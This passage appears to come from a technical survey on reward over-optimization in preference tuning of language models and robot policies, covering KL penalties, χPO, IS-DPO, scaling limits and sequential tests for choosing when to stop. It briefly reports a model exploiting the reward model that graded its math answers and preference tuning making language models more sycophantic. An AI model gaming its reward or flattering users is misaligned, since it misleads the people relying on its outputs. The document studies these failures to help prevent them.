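Training statistics barely predicted the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor how accurately the implicit reward ranked the pairs was a useful guide to the win rate. This is a reason to distrust choosing a saved robot policy by its reward gap, as Moletta and colleagues did for folding.

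Rafailov and colleagues also studied the fall in the likelihood of preferred answers. If the base model has already learned to imitate those answers, their average log[tuned/base] is approximately −KL(base || tuned), the negative of the forward KL, so it has to fall as the tuned model moves away from the base model. The win rate rose and then fell as this divergence grew, so some of the loss in likelihood happened while the model was improving.

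### When KL is too weak a restraint

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked whether over-optimization on a fixed dataset is unavoidable because the data lack the necessary information, or happens because existing methods use the data badly. They concluded that the methods are at fault, because a KL penalty doesn't properly reflect how much evidence the data contain.

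Their measure of evidence is the coverage coefficient,

C = E[tuned(a)/base(a)],

averaged over the tuned policy's own actions. If the labeled pairs come from the base policy, the number of comparisons needed to learn a good policy grows in proportion to that policy's C.

Two changes to a policy can have nearly the same KL penalty but very different values of C. In an invented example, raising one behavior's share from 20% to 60% gives a KL penalty of 0.38 nats and a C of 2.0, while raising another's from 0.1% to 10% gives 0.37 nats and a C of 10.8. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, which shrinks large ratios. In 500 runs of the base policy, about 100 would show the common behavior and most likely none would show the rare one.

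The χ² divergence averages the ratio itself and equals (C − 1)/2. Huang and colleagues add it to the KL penalty in a method called χPO. With z = tuned/base, the change to DPO is to replace log z with

z + log z,

along with a limit on the difference between the two scores. Under a KL penalty, a reward that varies by at most R can multiply an action's probability by roughly exp(R/β). Under the combined penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 11 instead of 22,000, ignoring constants.

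The proof that KL is too weak uses a small problem constructed for it. With n comparisons, DPO's error in this problem shrinks only as 1/log n for any choice of β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons with χPO, but the square of the original number with DPO. Adding imitation of the base policy's answers, a remedy similar to FKPD's, doesn't prevent DPO's failure here. This is a worst case, and FKPD's good results show that a robot task need not resemble it. χPO's guarantee is also limited, because the best β depends on quantities unknown in advance and the error bound grows exponentially with the range of the reward.

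On the summarization task, the two methods had these win rates:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was much harder to ruin. At the usual setting, in the first row, it was hardly better than DPO, and with more passes it also lost 8.5 points. It would be awkward to apply to a diffusion policy, because it needs the ratio z as well as its logarithm. An error of 2 in an estimate of log z becomes a factor of 7.4 in z.

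### Reweighting old comparisons

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to the age of the data. Let ρ be the difference between log[tuned/base] for the preferred answer and for the rejected one. Near the start of training, the DPO loss on a pair is approximately

log 2 − (β/2)ρ + (β²/8)ρ².

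The middle term favors the preferred answer, and the squared term restrains the policy. If the pairs come from the current policy, the squared term pushes in the same direction as a reverse KL penalty. With recorded pairs, this holds only while the policy stays close to the base policy. In an example with four actions, the directions of the squared term and the KL penalty diverged more as β became smaller, and could even be partly opposite.

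Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [tuned(A)/base(A)] · [tuned(B)/base(B)],

up to a cap. The weighting makes old pairs count as often as the current policy would produce them. (The printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the cap, which would create a minimum instead of a maximum, so it is probably a misprint.) Pairs that the policy has moved away from gradually stop affecting it, and training fades out without anyone choosing a stopping point. On the summarization task with a small β, this happened at about 30 nats. Most of the other methods in the comparison peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, with χPO the exception.

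The improvement on general conversation was modest. GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers in 74.0% of comparisons when the tuning used IS-DPO, 71.1% when it used DPO and 67.2% when it used χPO. On another benchmark, χPO did slightly better than IS-DPO.

Long robot runs would make the weights hard to use. A run's ratio is the product of the ratios for all its actions, so after a moderate change in the policy, most recorded runs would have weights near zero and a few would reach the cap. Weighting short action sequences separately would be more practical, but it would not correct for changes in the situations the robot reaches.

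### How much tuning a set of labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a policy has a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons are available, its average gain in true reward is at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here s is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve lies about s√(2 log N) above the average. Labels on 2M answers therefore can't lead to anything much better than the best of them.

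The formula suggests a KL budget of about log(1 + 2pM), because a larger budget doesn't raise the maximum gain. Chen and colleagues collected 1,024 comparisons for each reward on the block-pushing robot. With that many comparisons and p = 1, the budget would be 7.6 nats and the maximum gain 3.9 standard deviations. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the maximum gain by only about a quarter.

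Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is less certain than the main finding that each further gain requires many times more data. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. The theory sets a maximum but doesn't explain why performance falls after the peak.

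It also assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so a label gives no information about answers outside the comparison. In robot tasks, though, similar behaviors often have similar rewards. If a user likes a 2 cm gap between the pusher and the forbidden corner, a 3 cm gap is probably fine too. This may be why 1,024 comparisons were enough to learn a reward for the pusher's position, although Gao and colleagues' proxies were close to chance with twice as many. Most robot preference datasets are even smaller. *PrefPI* needed only 150 labeled runs to change how high a real arm carried a cube, so the language model threshold isn't a general minimum.

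### What carries over to robots

The closed-form optimum applies to both robots and language models. Luo and colleagues used it to predict wrong-object failures. They cite work that used the same condition, an above-average score, to explain why preference tuning can make language models more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with the user.

Likelihood also falls in both fields. In diffusion policies, this shows up as the rising denoising errors that Shan and colleagues measured. Some fall in likelihood accompanies improvement in language models, so a rise in these errors isn't necessarily a failure.

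Language models and robot policies are both tuned against imperfect proxies, but the proxies can be wrong about different kinds of output. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward to answers far from the proxy's training data, which a model can avoid by staying close to the base model. In the drawer task, the reward model already scored the base policy's own runs incorrectly, so staying close to that policy doesn't avoid the errors.

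### Measuring distance over a whole run

KL divergence adds up over the words of an answer or the decisions in a robot run, and for a diffusion policy the usual bound also sums over the denoising steps. Luo and colleagues' policies make 75 decisions per run, with five denoising steps each. Their final KL divergence of 2.15 nats per decision therefore comes to about 161 nats per run, compared with only 10 nats for best-of-n sampling with 60,000 samples.

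Part of that difference comes from the bound, which divides each squared shift by 2σ². Luo and colleagues set σ to 0.05, and halving σ would quadruple the result for the same shift.

A KL limit that is safe for one tuning method can't be assumed safe for another, even on the same robot task. The selectors that chose among 24 fixed noise sequences ended an average of 2.07 nats from a uniform choice, and success fell. Tuning the full network from the same base policy took it to 161 nats by the measure above, and success rose. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement.

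No published robot study appears to trace true performance against KL divergence through a full rise and fall. The nearest equivalent is the set of four checkpoints from Luo and colleagues' second base policy, converted here to whole runs:

| KL per run (nats) | d | Gain in success (points) | Gain divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| 76 | 8.7 | 3.1 | 0.36 |
| 122 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 0.56 |
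| 161 | 12.7 | 8.4 | 0.66 |

If the language model formula held here, the last column would equal α − β log d and would fall as d grew, but it rises. Success rates and reward scores are different quantities, and there are only four points, but these results do not support using the formula to predict where this robot's performance would peak. The nut-fitting policy that Gumbsch and colleagues trained followed another pattern, in which the proxy reward rose but true success never did.

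### Where the comparison breaks down

A robot's mistakes compound, so even a small KL divergence can make it fail much more often. Suppose tuning raises the chance of an unrecoverable slip from 0.01% to 1% at each of 75 decisions. The chance of completing the run without a slip falls from 99% to 47%, but the change adds at most 2.7 nats of divergence, less than 2% of the figure in the last row of the table. A language model can also go wrong early in a long answer, but it can sometimes correct itself in the next sentence, while a robot that has pushed a block onto the floor may have no way to get it back.

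Robot tasks, however, often have a physical test of success. For example, researchers can measure how far a drawer opened, both in a simulator and on a real cabinet. The language model experiments above used another model as the judge, so their gold scores could also differ from what people want. Physical measurement helps less with preferences such as a neat fold, where someone still has to decide what counts as neat.

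A physical test can also be too narrow. In the main drawer experiment, tuning on Robometer's score increased wrong-object failures slightly more than it increased successes. The policy improved if success is the only measure. But if opening the wrong drawer harms the user as much as opening the right one helps, the policy became slightly worse, and the same training run counts as over-optimization.

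## Deciding when to stop with few robot trials

Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier saved version of the policy (a checkpoint), while the preference signal's score is still rising. Each update changes the policy a little, so fewer updates usually leave it closer to the base policy. When Gao and colleagues tuned language models without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so stopping halfway would have left about a quarter of it.

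A KL penalty limits the same distance however long training runs, because the policy settles where a further gain in reward no longer outweighs the added divergence. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that, with a suitable weight, the penalty is equivalent to a fixed limit on the divergence. Early stopping has no such equivalence, because the policy it produces may not be the highest-scoring one at that distance.

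### Does a penalty do more than stopping sooner?

Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty weight, using a language model and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so an unpenalized run stopped at the right moment did just as well. They called the effect "akin to early stopping" and left the penalty out of their other experiments.

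Gao and colleagues also warned that their result could be especially sensitive to training settings. PPO limits how far each update moves the policy, and this limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain. An algorithm without such a limit might benefit more from a penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL distance but requires more training steps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, agrees with Gao and colleagues, noting that the penalty slows training and may not improve the outcome.

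Other restraints can work better than either. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that restricts the policy to behavior covered by the reward model's training data. The models trained with KL penalties began to over-optimize at smaller divergences than those trained with the other method. KL divergence alone evidently doesn't determine where a reward model is reliable, so no stopping distance can mark that boundary exactly.

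The clearest robot example of a penalty doing more than early stopping comes from Poyarkov and colleagues. Their penalty sped up the tuning of OpenVLA and had vanished by the end of training. But it pulled the policy toward a separately trained one that already succeeded in 82% of familiar scenes, not toward the policy that tuning started from. The penalty therefore worked partly by training the policy to imitate another, which early stopping can't do.

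For someone with one robot, it may matter more that a single training run with saved checkpoints offers many distances to choose from afterwards, while each new penalty weight requires another run. Chen and colleagues had to tune their block-pushing policy seven times to compare seven weights. However, a penalty works without anyone monitoring the run.

### What to watch during training

| Signal | Needs robot runs? | What it can miss |
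|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | Yes | Over-optimization, which raises this score by definition |
| Accuracy on held-out preference pairs | No | Both actions in a pair becoming less likely |
| Likelihood of preferred actions, or denoising error | No | Whether a fall in likelihood does any harm |
| KL divergence from the base policy | Not at recorded states | Whether the change is good, and changes in situations outside the sample |
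| Success on the tuned task | Yes | Wrong outcomes that grow along with success |
| Rates of specific wrong outcomes | Yes | Failures that nobody thought to count |
| Success on a fixed set of older tasks | Yes | Skills outside the set |

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured how well signals that need no robot runs predict success on a real robot. The study trained four kinds of policy by imitation to put a ball in a basket, then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 runs on a real arm. More training data reduced the error and raised success. But among policies of one kind trained on the same data, the error in the actions did not show which would succeed more often.

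Across different kinds of policy, ranking by action error almost reversed the ranking by success, partly because the errors cover different lengths of time for different policies. The diffusion policy with the lowest action error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its rest position. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Preference tuning for slow or cautious movement might produce the same failure, so it is worth counting separately.

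Cowling also gives a reason not to stop training just because the denoising error is rising. For the same diffusion policies, the denoising error on held-out demonstrations rose to between 3.5 and 5.1 times its value at the first checkpoint, while the error in the actions produced after denoising stayed level or fell, by as much as 29%. Comparing those actions with the recorded ones is therefore a better check than the denoising error, though still a weak one.

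*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) improves on the plain average of these errors. Its score ignores a deviation from a recorded action if successful runs differ by that much in similar situations. Larger deviations lower the score for that moment, and the scores are multiplied along the run, so an early mistake also reduces the credit for everything after it. On eight simulated tasks with 12 checkpoints per training run, the score's rank correlation with actual success was 0.83, versus 0.52 for ordinary validation loss.

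After preference tuning, the recorded runs would have to show the preferred style, or the policy would score worse for making the change the user wanted. Ten successful runs per task were enough in those experiments, and they could come from a policy instead of a person. Old demonstrations of other tasks could serve as an easy first check for skill loss, although Kim and colleagues did not test this.

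Ackermann and colleagues suggest watching the size of the gradient, which determines each update. In one of their runs, as a small language model learned to exploit the reward model that graded its math answers, the gradient grew and true performance collapsed. Their explanation is that a reward model's errors often form sharp peaks, where a small change in behavior changes the score a lot. Their proof assumes continuous actions, which suits robots, but it also assumes that the true reward changes gradually with the action. That can fail in a grasp, where a few millimeters can decide between success and failure. The proof also doesn't cover a reward that is wrong over a broad region, as the drawer reward may be.

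### What a comparison costs

Robot trials have to settle what these signals can't. For two policies with true success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation gives the number of trials needed for each policy:

n ≈ 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| True rates | Trials per policy |
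|---|---|
| 92% and 56% success | 19 |
| 98% and 80% success | 44 |
| 98% and 90% success | 134 |
| 98% and 95% success | 585 |
| 10% and 24% wrong-object failures | 109 |

The formula is rough for rates this close to 0% or 100%, but it shows the scale of the problem. The third row is the change in success that Chen and colleagues reported on block pushing. With 20 trials per policy, Fisher's exact test would detect a drop of that size only about 3% of the time, so an engineer who saw no significant drop would have learned almost nothing. Rates nearer 50% are even harder to tell apart. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy.

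Each additional checkpoint requires more trials and adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose an engineer compares five checkpoints with the base policy and divides the 5% false-alarm rate equally among the comparisons. Distinguishing a 98% success rate from a 90% one then takes about 200 trials per policy, or 1,200 in total, compared with 268 for a single comparison. At two minutes per trial, that is 40 hours instead of nine.

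All these figures assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that a shared setup, the same operator or continuous operation can make trials resemble one another. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by running their Franka arm trials in 120 rounds. In each round, they ran the base policy and one policy trained on each reward, in random order, so that a gradual change in the setup would affect all the policies alike.

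### Stopping the trials early

Fixing the number of trials in advance wastes trials if the difference turns out to be large. But repeating an ordinary significance test after every few trials isn't valid, because each test is another opportunity for a chance difference to appear significant. With ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is about 19%.

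Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the results. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) present one such test, STEP, in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*. STEP spreads the permitted 5% risk of a false positive over a planned maximum number of trials, and calculates in advance which counts of successes justify stopping at each point. They applied it to two checkpoints from one training run on towel folding, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 to 23 trials per checkpoint, depending on the planned maximum. The error on held-out actions differed by only 16% between these checkpoints, so it gave little indication of the large gap in success.

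STEP still needs many trials to detect a small difference. In another experiment, one policy succeeded in 59% of trials under one mix of scenes and 68% under another, and STEP had not reached a decision after 100 trials under each. If those were the true rates, a confident decision would require a budget of about 500 trials.

Graded scores help more. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare policies on any bounded score, such as the share of subtasks completed. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with scores r₁ for the new policy and r₀ for the old one, it updates

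X ← X · [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)],

where the method chooses ξ, between 0 and 1, before seeing the pair. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore look after every pair and stop when X reaches 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeded would be enough.

On five real-robot tasks with a planned total of 500 trials, STEP needed 376 using success alone, while N-SCORE needed 286 using partial credit. On two of the tasks, success alone could not distinguish the policies within 50 trials each, but partial credit could. However, partial credit measures something different from success, since a tuned policy might complete more subtasks on average and still finish the whole task less often.

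For early stopping, the more useful conclusion is often that success has *not* fallen by more than some tolerated amount δ. N-SCORE's argument extends to this if the evaluator adds δ to each difference:

X ← X · [1 + ξ(r_tuned − r_base + δ)].

If the true drop is δ or more, X again doesn't grow on average, so reaching 20 is good evidence of a smaller drop. Suppose both policies really succeed 98% of the time and the user tolerates a drop of eight percentage points. With ξ = 0.8, X would take roughly 65 pairs on average to reach 20.

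*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends sequential testing to many policies and limits the chance of making even one wrong ranking. When the method settles a comparison, it reassigns that comparison's share of the permitted error to the unsettled ones. On one set of four policies, this took about half as many real trials as dividing the error equally. A variant gives the whole permitted error to one comparison at a time, in a fixed order. It can get stuck on a hard comparison, which is a drawback for ranking but suits early stopping, because an engineer can test checkpoints in order of training and stop at the first one that can't be shown to be safe.

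### Simulation, and the luck of the best checkpoint

Simulated trials don't need a robot, but their usefulness varies widely. Badithela and colleagues scored six general-purpose policies with a world model, a network that predicts video of what the robot's actions would do. The scores had a correlation of only 0.05 with the policies' real results. After further training on data from the robot, the model's scores on a towel-folding task had a correlation of 0.89. They use such scores only to plan the real trials, so a bad prediction doesn't make the final ranking less reliable. On the towel-folding task, even the good predictions only reduced the number of real trials from 204 to 195.

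Kim and colleagues review other methods, which combine real and simulated trials in one estimate. The evaluator runs a policy in matched real and simulated scenes, then in many more simulated ones, and uses the extra runs to correct for luck in the choice of matched scenes. If real and simulated outcomes correlate at ρ, this can cut the estimate's variance by up to a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number of real trials needed by at most a quarter, and a correlation of 0.9 by at most about four fifths. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues note that existing methods of this kind don't address comparisons between policies.

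Testing many checkpoints also makes the best one look better than it is. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 20 trials, the highest observed rate will average about 93%. When a checkpoint is chosen for its low rate of wrong outcomes, that low rate is also partly luck. Fresh trials of the chosen checkpoint remove the bias. Luo and colleagues avoided it by deciding in advance to report the policy from the last round of training.

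### A stopping procedure

The following procedure is a synthesis of these results, and no published study has tested it as a whole.

1. Before tuning, write down the wanted change, the largest acceptable drop in success and the wrong outcomes to count. Choose a fixed set of older tasks.
2. Run the base policy, label the outcomes and check whether the preference signal favors any of the wrong ones. If it does, repair the signal before tuning.
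3. Save checkpoints throughout training and record each one's KL divergence from the original base policy, even if the method updates its reference.
4. Use the cheap signals to discard checkpoints, for example where the finished actions have moved far from both the old and the preferred behavior. Don't use them to pick a winner.
5. Test a few of the remaining checkpoints on the robot, starting with the least changed and alternating with the base policy. Measure the wanted change, and use a sequential test to check that success has not dropped too far. Treat the limit on each wrong outcome in the same way.
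6. Stop when a checkpoint delivers enough of the wanted change. If one fails a test or uses up its trials without a decision, go back to the last one that passed.
7. Run the chosen checkpoint on the older tasks, and repeat the main measurements with fresh trials.

Each limit in step 5 uses part of the permitted error, so a longer list of wrong outcomes requires more trials. In step 7, a few trials on each of many tasks are more informative than many trials on a few tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point about unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters more than the number of runs.

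### When an earlier stop doesn't help

Stopping early works when the gain comes before the harm. In *PrefPI*'s simulated experiments, the policy could usually make half of its total shift with little loss of success. If the signal favors a wrong behavior from the first update, there is no safe period. Under weak optimization, raising β shrinks the change in every outcome's share by the same factor, so the ratio of harm to benefit stays the same. Stopping sooner should have a similar effect.

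Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures and successes both rose from the first checkpoint they evaluated. Stopping early would therefore have reduced how often the robot opened the wrong drawer, but also how often it opened the right one.
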